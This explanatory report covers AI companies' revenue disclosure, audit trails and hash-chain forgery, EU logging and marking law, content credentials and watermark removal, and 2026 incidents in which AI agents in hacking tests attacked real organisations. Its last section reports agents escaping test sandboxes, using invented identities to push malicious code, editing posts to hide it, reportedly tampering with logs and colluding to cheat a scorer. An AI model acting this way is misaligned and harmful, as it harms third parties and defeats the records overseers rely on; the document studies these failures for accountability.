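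Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider 100 dollars to use an AI model, and the provider keeps 30. Anthropic can record 100 dollars of revenue and 30 dollars of expenses. For certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own 70 dollars as revenue. Either way, the AI company has 70 dollars left. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, and the choice depends partly on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the service.

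The higher figure came from information that OpenAI shared with investors who wanted to compare it with Anthropic on the same basis. If the change of basis explains the whole gap, partners kept about 20 billion dollars a year. But an outsider can't calculate how much OpenAI sells through them. Partner sales would be 40 billion dollars a year if OpenAI keeps half of what those customers pay, and 25 billion if it keeps a fifth.

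The word "annualised" adds to the uncertainty. Landymore explains that OpenAI calculates its annualised figure by adding a projection based on recent usage to its income from active subscriptions. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's actual third-quarter revenue was about 17 billion dollars, 1.7 times OpenAI's. That puts OpenAI's at about 10 billion, or 40 billion over a full year. Figures of 40, 50 and 70 billion could therefore all describe the same business in the same autumn. If each company used its usual method for the quarter, the comparison overstates Anthropic's lead.

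The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) reports that the company itself had given the higher figure. This was deception only in the weak sense that readers who took the figure for revenue under OpenAI's usual method believed something false, whether or not anyone meant them to. Revenue figures need a provenance record as much as datasets do, and here a sentence explaining the method would have prevented the mistake.

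Some of these questions will be answered as AI companies list on the stock market, because a company listed in the United States must publish audited accounts and explain how it counts revenue. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and OpenAI is preparing to list in the first half of 2027. However, such accounts combine thousands of contracts into a few totals, so they are unlikely to show whether a particular seller paid for a better place in a chatbot's answers.

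### When secrecy is justified

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this information private, one of which is that rivals could copy a training recipe. IBM earned every available point for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources behind its model, but it risked less by doing so because the model was small and did not compete with the most capable ones.

Security is another reason for withholding information, since a detailed description of a filter helps people get around it. But the risk depends on how detailed the description is. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies had described how they protect their models from theft. The eight include Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

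A third concern is that people will exploit a system once they know its rules. Kroll and several co-authors have argued that disclosure might help tax cheats avoid an audit. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin replies that trying to game a well-designed system has good results. Someone who raises their credit score by paying off debts has become a better borrower. A system that used water bills to detect benefit fraud would be easy to fool, but that is mainly a reason to look for better evidence.

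Rudin's reply works well for credit but less well for shopping. A seller who knew exactly how much customer reviews counted in a ranking could buy fake ones and rank higher without improving the product. The shopping assistant's operator therefore has a good reason to keep the exact weights from sellers. That reason doesn't justify keeping them from an auditor, or hiding from customers that sellers pay.

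Some European legal scholars want much stricter limits on secrecy. They argue that policymakers have replaced transparency with explanation. Outsiders can read a disclosed document and draw their own conclusions, but when a company explains its system, it chooses what to include, and outsiders may be unable to check the account. The scholars made this criticism of the draft EU AI Act, objecting that it gave regulators access to important information but bound them to confidentiality, which would leave journalists, courts and parliaments with little information.

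The scholars are most concerned about public authorities. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a fraud detection system disproportionately flagged families with a migration background, and officials told parents who objected that they couldn't see the inputs. The scholars argue that governments should require suppliers to give up trade secrecy as a condition of sale, and should consider not using a system for high-stakes decisions if no supplier agrees. This seems right where the state can take away someone's income, because the person can't choose another tax office. The final version of the AI Act addressed part of the criticism by adding a right to complain to regulators and, for some decisions, a right to an explanation.

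The case for openness is weaker for a private company whose customers can leave, but customers can leave for good reasons only if they know what they are being sold. It helps to ask whom a secret is being kept from. Keeping a training recipe secret protects a company from its rivals, whereas hiding that a recommendation was paid for works mainly against the customer, who might have chosen differently. An operator could disclose that a seller paid, and give the contract and the weights to an auditor bound by confidentiality, while losing very little that it has a fair claim to protect.

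### Reticence and deception

Most obstacles to understanding an AI company's business are ordinary commercial ones. Someone at Cursor knew which model Composer 2 came from, and someone at OpenAI knew how it had calculated the 70 billion dollars. The operator of the shopping assistant would have a signed contract. To find these facts, investigators need access to documents and people and a legal right to ask, but they don't need to understand a neural network.

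Specific questions are worth asking even of a company that may lie. If the company withholds its commission rates, an investigator at least knows what she doesn't know and can report that. If it instead falsely states in writing that nobody pays for recommendations, it takes a greater risk, because one seller with an invoice can prove the statement false.

The exception is a preference that nobody chose. If an assistant has learned to favour high-commission sellers because versions that did so earned more, the operator's staff could truthfully deny having any such policy. To recognise the pattern, an investigator would need both the contracts, to see which sellers pay high commissions, and tests of the assistant, to see whether it favours them.

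## How logs and content credentials work, and what they prove

To find out why a shopping assistant favours certain sellers, or why a loan agent refused an applicant, an investigator needs records made at the time. Companies usually have some, but they are often scattered. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank has to work out which version of the model the customer used, what instructions it had and who approved them, and the answers are spread across test results, configuration files and emails. The paper proposes an *audit trail*, a single time-ordered record of what a system did and what people decided about it.

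### What goes into an audit trail

For the bank's loan agent, the trail might contain these entries:

| Event | What the entry records | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Hashes of the model, instructions and tools, and the tests they passed | The release software |
| Approval | Who approved the release, for what use, on what conditions and why | The person who approved it |
| Request | The applicant's details, the time and the version of the system | The bank's server |
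| Tool call | The exact query to the credit agency, and the reply | The program that runs the agent |
| Output | The score and the letter | The program that runs the agent |
| Review | Whether a loan officer confirmed or overruled the result | The officer, after signing in |

Ojewale and colleagues add two other kinds of entry for human actions. A waiver records that someone allowed an exception to the usual checks, and an attestation records that someone vouched for a fact, such as a dataset's licence. Every entry carries the same identifiers for the model and the release. Without these identifiers, an auditor could find the refusal and the approval but couldn't tell whether they concerned the same version.

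Under recent international guidance on agents, developers should also record the plans an agent rejected and how the information it looked up influenced its decisions. Much of this has to come from the model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect how the model reached its decisions. When agents from several companies work together, the guidance makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping the agents' audit trails consistent.

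The trail can be an ordinary file. Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small program that adds a line to a file for each event, and developers can attach it to common training software with a few lines of code. A company can also use a database whose entries can't be changed, or send its entries to a neutral organisation. To keep its raw logs private, it can publish a signed reference to an entry and the hashes of the files involved. A business customer can then check that two records match without reading them.

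### A chain of three entries

Most designs make later changes visible by linking the entries in a *hash chain*, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. Real chains use a function such as SHA-256, but a toy hash can show the principle. The toy hash here multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no previous hash, so it uses 000.

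| Entry | Previous hash | Calculation | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent reads a debt of 8,250 euros | 000 | 7 × 0 + 8,250 = 8,250 | 250 |
| 2. It calculates a score of 640 | 250 | 7 × 250 + 640 = 2,390 | 390 |
| 3. It sends refusal letter number 485 | 390 | 7 × 390 + 485 = 3,215 | 215 |

Suppose the bank's cut-off is 600, so the agent should have approved the loan. Someone at the bank changes the score to 540 to hide the mistake. The second entry now gives 7 × 250 + 540 = 2,290, so its hash should be 290, but the log still has 390. If the forger changes the hash to 290 as well, the third entry no longer matches the second, because it includes 390 as the previous hash.

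But the forger can correct the third entry as well. Its previous hash becomes 290 and its new hash becomes 515, since 7 × 290 + 485 = 2,515. All three entries now agree, so an auditor who checks the chain will find nothing wrong. Keeping the method secret wouldn't help, because the bank's own software must be able to calculate hashes.

The auditor can detect the forgery only if someone outside the bank kept the original final hash, 215. Storing a hash with someone outside is called *anchoring*, and a single anchored hash protects every earlier entry. The forger could still cheat with the toy hash by changing the letter's number to 185, which brings the final hash back to 215. But nobody knows how to find a second history with the same hash when the log uses SHA-256.

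Shortening a chain is even easier than rewriting it, because if the bank deletes the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes. Its verifier therefore keeps the latest hash and the number of entries outside the log. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has shortened it, but this is true only if the auditor gets the final hash from a source other than the log.

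Anchoring still leaves a gap, because a bank that lodges a hash every midnight can rewrite anything that happened since the last one. It could also keep two chains, lodge their hashes with different people, and show each investigator the more convenient chain. A public list on which everyone sees the same hashes prevents the bank from showing people different chains. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, suggests such a list or a storage service that blocks changes for a fixed period. Other designs use a blockchain, though a timestamping service can do the same job. The choice of technology matters less than who controls it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the bank's own staff run the log, the auditor still has to trust the bank, even if the log is unalterable.

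### Four properties of a record

A log can be tamper-proof without being complete or true, but a company that advertises "tamper-proof logs" may give customers the impression that its logs are all three.

| Property | What it means | What secures it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has altered the entries since they were written | Hashes and signatures, with a hash lodged elsewhere |
| Completeness | Every relevant event has an entry | Comparison with a record that someone else keeps |
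| Accuracy | The entries were true when written | Comparison with other evidence of the same events |
| Intelligibility | A qualified reader can work out what happened | Clear formats, recorded reasons and search tools |

Cryptography can show only whether a record has been altered and who signed it. Numbering the entries can reveal that one was deleted, but not that an event was never recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system that combines a hash chain with blockchain anchoring, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

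In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain can detect log entries that were false when written. They added a hash chain to the *harness* of a coding assistant called aider. The harness is the program that passes messages between a model and its tools, and it usually writes the log as well. They then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check all 28 times, because nobody had changed the false entries after the harness wrote them.

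Harnesses also omit information by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used programming harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends three, the harness rejects the message and asks for one, but records neither the rejected message nor its own request. This or a similar fault left calls out of the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model, though each record looked complete.

Careful reading is a poor substitute for a check. Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records and gave the altered and original versions to different readers. The best of three AI models flagged 49 per cent of the altered records as altered and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37 per cent of the altered records and 10 per cent of the originals. The researchers had refined the alterations until a strong model could not tell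 which version was altered even when it saw both, so clumsier forgeries would be easier to spot.

The same records were easy to understand. The three models correctly named the software fault the agent had been working on in 74 to 91 per cent of runs when they read the record, compared with at most 17 per cent when they saw only the finished code. But they overstated how well their answers were supported. The share of their evidence that they described as resting on something other than the agent's own words was 18 to 55 percentage points too high. An auditor who uses a model to read logs, as many will have to, should therefore not rely on it to assess how well the log supports its conclusions.

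### A second writer

Dai and colleagues address this with a second log that the harness does not write. A harness can falsify its own record, but it still has to send messages to the model and start programs. The researchers recorded these messages and program launches from outside the harness and compared the two logs. Entries found only in the outside log had been omitted from the harness's log, while entries found only in the harness's log had been added or changed.

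This exposed all 28 of aider's false records. In a stricter test, the researchers set the comparison rules before running three harnesses with a new model. They found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records, though they found that SWE-agent had dropped calls from 15 of these. The number of false alarms depends heavily on the rules. In an earlier test, the method found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because a run's last tool result never goes back to the model. Once the researchers allowed for this and some other harmless differences, the method flagged only one unaltered record.

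A dishonest harness could also give the model false information, which would then appear in both logs. The researchers built one that changed failed software tests into passes before the model saw them. The outside log of messages contained the same false result, but the log of programs contained the failure code the test program had returned, which was enough to catch all 11 cases.

The method depends on the operator being honest, because whoever runs the computers can rewrite both logs. But if a bank rents its model from another company, that company may have copies of every message. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the outside log exactly. A bank that runs its own model has no such outside copy unless it arranges for one. None of the 16 agent frameworks that the researchers examined came with a record that an outsider could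 check without trusting the software that wrote it.

### What the records can settle

Even good records can't settle a vague claim. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. An auditor first has to specify the period, the approval policy, which records would settle the claim and who writes each one. In the example, the policy covers emails with attachments. A person must approve the recipient and the exact file before the email is sent, and a separate server must record the approval.

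For one email in March, the agent's log, the approval server and the mail server all show the same recipient and file, so that email met the policy. For another, the agent's log contains only a click on a confirmation button, and the approval server has no matching entry. If the approval server's log is complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim about March. For a third email, the firm has lost the approval server's log for that hour. The auditor can't tell whether anyone approved it, and should report the missing log as a separate fault instead of assuming a violation.

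The mail server shows four emails from the agent's account, while the agent's signed log lists three. The log's signatures and hash chain are valid. The agent may have sent the fourth email outside its normal route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account.

Zhao generalizes from such cases and proves that an agent's log alone cannot confirm, without risking error, that the agent followed the rules. Suppose the log lists only approved emails. The agent may have sent only those, or it may also have sent an unapproved one and left it out, and the log would be the same either way. One well-documented violation can disprove a claim of compliance, but confirming the claim requires an independent record in which any violation would have appeared.

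Zhao's proof, like the argument that transparency is impossible, applies only when the agent or its operators write all the evidence. The proof also requires certainty, but an auditor who needs only reasonable assurance can accept an imperfect second record if it is likely to reveal omissions. Neither record would show whether the person who clicked "approve" had read the email.

### What European law requires of logs

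The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, which include most software that assesses people's creditworthiness. *Article 12*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records should help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, and not for a bank's loan agent. Logs from those identification systems must include at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result.

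Two further articles cover storage. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, Mishcon de Reya's copy of the law, requires the company that supplies the system to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, normally at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for the organisation that uses the system. Each must keep only the logs it controls, so a bank that leaves all logging to its supplier may have little to keep. Financial institutions must store their logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

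The six-month minimum is short for some disputes. If an organisation deletes its logs after six months, a person it refused in January who discovers in August that it used the wrong data will find the logs gone. None of the three articles requires a hash chain, a copy held by someone else or a comparison between two records. An operator's logs could therefore satisfy these articles and still not prove a particular claim, which is Zhao's main criticism of Article 12.

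Technical standards are supposed to supply the details, but they are late. The EU cited this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to Zhao, the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final draft in August 2026, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in late September. A separate draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, calls for tamper-evident records of what agents do. However, the minimum contents it lists include the action an agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, so a log could meet the minimum by showing that the agent sent an email, without showing to whom.

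### The costs of keeping everything

Storage is usually the smallest cost of logging, and paying people to investigate what the logs contain costs far more. In Dai and colleagues' strict test, the outside log needed 2.78 times as much space as the records it was used to check, mostly because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version. Without those repeats, it would have needed 1.08 times as much. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 applications a day and each produces a megabyte of records. At the 2.78 ratio, the records and the outside log together take up about 38 gigabytes a day, or about 7 terabytes over six months. Storing 7 terabytes costs about 140 dollars a month at two cents per gigabyte per month.

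Privacy is harder to protect, because a complete log of loan applications is also a detailed file on everyone who applied, and deleting an old entry would break the chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the personal details separately and building the chain from hashes of them. The operator can then erase the details later without breaking the chain.

Erased details can sometimes be recovered from the hash that remains in the log. If an entry contains the hash of a debt between 0 and 100,000 euros, a computer can hash every possible amount in under a second and find the one that matches. To prevent this, the operator can append a long random number to the debt before hashing it, then erase that number along with the debt. An auditor can then confirm that a decision took place, but can no longer check whether the debt was right. Whoever sets the retention period therefore has to weigh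 the applicant's privacy against her interest in a later correction.

Logs also attract thieves because they gather an agent's tool calls in one place, and those calls may contain passwords, customer messages and internal documents. Google's guidance for agents warns that operators have to protect the logs as well as the agent. A hash chain doesn't prevent this kind of theft, because it doesn't hide the log's contents.

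Logs also record what the people who work with a system do. The bank's audit trail would show how long each loan officer spent on an application and how often she overruled the agent. An auditor needs the second figure to judge whether people or the software make the decisions. But if managers use it to question officers who overrule the agent too often, officers will start to agree with the agent, and their review will become a formality. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using logs to justify surveillance, and want access to the logs to be limited and recorded. The AI Act requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system at work, but that notice alone doesn't stop managers from using the logs this way.

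### Signed labels for images

A log stays with the operator, whereas a picture made by an AI system travels. To let viewers trace such files, a group of companies that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2021. Its standard defines *content credentials*, which are signed provenance records attached to images, videos and other files. An image generator creates one as follows:

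1. It writes down statements about the image, such as the time and the fact that an AI model made it.
2. It hashes the image and the statements, and lists the hashes in a document called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and adds a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. It stores all this inside the image file.

A viewer's software recalculates the hashes and checks the signature to detect changes as small as a single pixel. An editing program that supports the standard can add a new manifest that includes the old one, so the file carries its history, much like a hash chain.

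Content credentials have the same weakness as logs, because a valid signature doesn't make a statement true. In 2025 a photographer found that a Nikon camera would sign a picture it had not taken if he used its multiple-exposure function. Nikon suspended the service and revoked its certificates, although the signatures themselves had worked as designed.

Credentials are also easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without them, and many websites remove them when compressing uploads. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with content credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in a description they had to open. The same month, the publication Indicator reported that platforms had correctly labelled only about 30 per cent of its 516 test posts. Several of the companies that run these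 platforms had publicly supported the standard, so cryptography was probably not the main problem.

### Watermarks

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern in the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot. Google's SynthID, for example, alters an image too slightly for people to notice, but a detector can find the changes. A watermark holds much less information than a manifest, but it can contain a reference number that a viewer's software can use to look up a lost manifest online.

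A text watermark influences which words the generator chooses. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the generator uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then slightly favours the green ones. If the lists are equally long, ordinary text should contain about 100 green words out of 200. A passage with 140 would occur by chance less than once in ten million.

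The evidence weakens quickly in shorter or edited text. If 14 words in a 20-word passage are green, the proportion is the same as in the longer passage, but chance alone would produce at least that many about 6 per cent of the time. If someone rewrites the longer passage until only 120 of its 200 words are green, ordinary text would have at least that many about three times in a thousand, which is too often for a teacher who checks thousands of essays. Nikola Jovanović and colleagues also showed in 2024 that an attacker could learn enough about some text watermarks to forge or remove them, using less than 50 dollars' worth of queries.

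A detector also works only for the watermarks it was built to find, so Google's detector will not find another company's watermark. Someone who downloads an open model can often switch off its watermark by deleting a line of code.

### The EU's marking rules and missing labels

Since August 2026 the AI Act has required marks on synthetic images, audio, video and text. DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* explains that companies that provide generators must add marks that software can detect. Organisations that use generators must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has taken editorial control of the text. Providers of generators on the market before August had until 2 December to add the marks. The duty to add marks has exceptions, including one for tools that only assist with standard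 editing.

The law requires marks that are effective, reliable and robust as far as is technically feasible, and that work across different systems. It doesn't prescribe C2PA or any other technique. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) presents voluntary, practical steps for complying. Independent experts drew up the code, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). In an early draft, they wrote that no single technique was enough and asked companies to combine signed data with an invisible watermark, which makes sense because the two fail in different ways.

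Even so, a missing credential is almost no evidence of whether AI made a picture. Suppose 300 of 1,000 pictures on a website came from AI generators. The generators attached credentials to 180 of them, and the website removed nine-tenths of those, leaving 18. Of the 982 pictures without a credential, 282 are AI-generated, so a missing credential lowers the probability that AI made a picture only from 30 to 29 per cent.

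If nearly all generators attached credentials and websites preserved 95 per cent of them, only 15 of the 715 pictures without credentials would be AI-generated, or about 2 per cent. But this average would mislead a journalist checking a picture that may be forged. A forger has a strong reason to remove the credential, so the journalist learns little from its absence, however common credentials become.

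A photograph isn't suspect just because it lacks a camera credential. Most cameras don't attach one, and a photographer in a dangerous place may remove it to protect herself or the people in the picture. An AI credential can also be accurate and still mislead. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph could make a trivial change to it with an AI editor, which would record that AI had altered the image.

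## What transcripts showed in the incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI agents attacked real companies and people during tests of their hacking skills, although the testers had meant the attacks to stay inside an exercise. The testers had transcripts of nearly everything the agents did, so these incidents show what almost complete records can achieve. Four questions help to judge this: did anyone notice the incident, and could investigators reconstruct it, establish who or what did it, and explain it?

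Most of the tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop a model from helping with hacking, to see what it can do without them.

OpenAI disclosed the first case on 21 July. Its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. The news prompted Anthropic to search its own transcripts. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The instructions for each exercise said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic later found a fourth case.

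Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had allowed internet access on purpose. According to its *Incident Report*, it tested seven models in 122 runs, and in 10 of them an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, using invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but a human reviewer refused.

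### How the incidents came to light

All of these agents left transcripts as they worked. In Britain, the first alert did not come from reading them, and nobody at Anthropic read them with this question in mind until months later.

| Incident | When it happened | When the tester found it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Staff were collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator |
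| Anthropic, three other models | From April | 24 July | OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review |
| AISI, mainly Claude Mythos 5 | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | A security alarm about network traffic |

AISI's alarm went off because data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's transcript within minutes and ended all the runs within an hour. By then the unsanctioned activity had gone on for up to three days. OpenAI also did not know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

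Anthropic began its search on 23 July, found three incidents the next day, and reviewed 141,006 runs in all. From April until then, it had lacked a reason to look. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, so they had not alerted the company.

The search missed the January case because it did not cover the relevant transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had relied on AI agents to find runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and the agents overlooked one set. Employees found it in August while assembling files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's review therefore helped uncover the case before METR reported anything, because someone had to make a complete list of what to hand over.

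### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial filter for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, left 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent, for Claude to review. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

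Reading 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take a person about 80 working years, so a model has to do most of the reading. Here, a Claude model judged whether other Claude models had misbehaved. An investigator who doubted Anthropic's models would want at least to repeat the second stage with another company's model.

Finding all four known incidents is weak evidence that the scan works. A scan that missed half of all such incidents would still catch all four about 6 per cent of the time, since 0.5^4 is 0.0625. Anthropic's staff also knew what these four looked like. Planting staged break-ins among the transcripts and counting the misses, as auditors can do with planted faults, would give a better estimate of the scan's miss rate. The scan's first stage also misses cases where a model did harm without going online.

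A scan for serious break-ins gives little information about smaller incidents. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In July, for instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The company called the impact of such actions minimal, and the tip was marked as spam. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and *The Business Times*. During the delay, detectives could not use the company's transcript because they didn't know it existed.

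Other testers have also searched their archives. AISI had scanned around 40,000 old transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Before resuming its riskiest tests, AISI made several changes, including monitoring evaluations while they run (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

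### Reconstructing the events

Once investigators knew which transcripts to read, they could establish in detail what had happened. In Anthropic's most serious case, Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions. Anthropic can tell that the model first reached the real internet at around action 30 and decided to publish a malicious software package between actions 60 and 69. The model spent most of the run trying to open the accounts it needed, and published the package at around action 1,400. Fifteen outside systems installed it.

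In the British case, two organisations reviewed the same runs. UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, which together with the Sol run matches AISI's total of ten. This agreement confirms that both organisations read the transcripts the same way, but not that the transcripts were accurate. The network traffic and the pages left on GitHub, where the software project was hosted, are better evidence on that point.

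Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) warns against confusing the ten runs that contained unsanctioned actions with ten others, in which Mythos 5 had received faulty instructions that ruled out the intended solution. In seven of those others, it tried to attack the forbidden route.

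The transcripts preserved what the agents removed elsewhere. When someone on GitHub challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A visitor to the page would have seen the edited version, but AISI could read the original posts and the agent's deliberations about adopting a new identity because the agent had not changed the transcript. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents went further and tried to tamper with logs.

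OpenAI let three outsiders, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, work on its premises for a total of six days. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can't see the redacted material, but this assurance comes from people outside the company.

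The investigators had little time for the amount of material. About 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, had communicated through a message board that nobody had authorised. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages, or over 11,000 for each day the investigators were on site. Fortune reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, although a web version of their report gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI's own 37-page report covers what happened before the attack and in the days after it, so the public depends mostly on the company for information about those periods.

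### Attributing the acts

Outsiders found it hard to tell who had done what. The maintainer in the British case dealt with what looked like several people, but one agent had invented them all. Several agents could also use the same account. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GitHub's records could therefore list the acts of several agents under one account. Only the transcripts could separate the agents, because each transcript belonged to a known run of a known model.

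Naming the model was not enough in the Hugging Face attack, because the agents shared what they learned on the message board. Greenblatt reports that within four hours they found a general way to cheat on their test, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. If one agent suggests a method, a second improves it and a third uses it, complete transcripts can show each contribution but not which agent to call responsible, and that question may not have a useful answer.

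Determining which people were responsible requires records other than transcripts. The transcripts of Anthropic's incidents show models using an internet connection that should not have existed, but not who left it open. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, and said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. An investigator would need contracts, configuration files and emails between the two companies to check that account. In Britain, the cause was partly a deliberate decision. UK AISI says it had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

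### An explanation withdrawn

Anthropic's first explanation, in July, was that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. The company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, meaning how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. This seemed reasonable, since the models' instructions stated that there was no internet access and the models repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their reasoning.

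In September the company withdrew that explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". A fuller investigation had found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence against this. Early in the run, for instance, the model wrote that publishing its package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026, which was correct.

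To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, the researchers showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified about 1 per cent as signs of a real system, described 72 per cent as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the rest. The model could therefore interpret this evidence, but interpreted it differently in the middle of its task.

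### Re-running a transcript with different evidence

Such a comparison shows that the stated belief was poorly founded, but not whether it caused the attack. To test that, the researchers took the transcript up to a chosen action, changed something Mythos 5 had just seen, and let it continue from there many times. Another model made up the replies to Mythos 5's commands, so no real systems were affected. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed the internet was simulated, stronger evidence that the internet was real should have changed what it wrote and made it attack less often.

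Evidence about whether the target was real changed only what the model wrote. Signs of a real system, added just before the model settled on its plan, raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. Signs of a simulation made no clear difference to its actions either.

Belief did matter, however. Several strong hints had not stopped the attack, but when the researchers inserted a line stating that the computer was on the public internet and not part of the exercise, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route. In 22 per cent of these runs, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

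The researchers also tested whether the model was carrying on mainly because it had already begun. They inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and 40 per cent of the time when three of its own turns came in between. It never stopped without a reminder.

Re-running a transcript can also show that a model's good behaviour was less likely than it seemed. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an unnamed research model eventually recognised that its target was a real company and stopped its attack. In July, Anthropic gave this as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. But when researchers restarted the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs. If each further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 per cent chance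 of stopping, it would stop within a hundred actions about 43 per cent of the time. If its decisions were linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely. The original transcript accurately recorded the model stopping, but it couldn't show how likely the model had been to continue.

This method has several weaknesses. The researchers usually restarted a run partway through, so the model's context still included its earlier harmful actions, which may be partly why it continued. The invented replies may have been unrealistic. Other AI models classified most of the results, and people could check only some of them. Anthropic trusts comparisons between altered and unaltered runs more than any single percentage, and says it still relies most on written reasoning and answers to questions.

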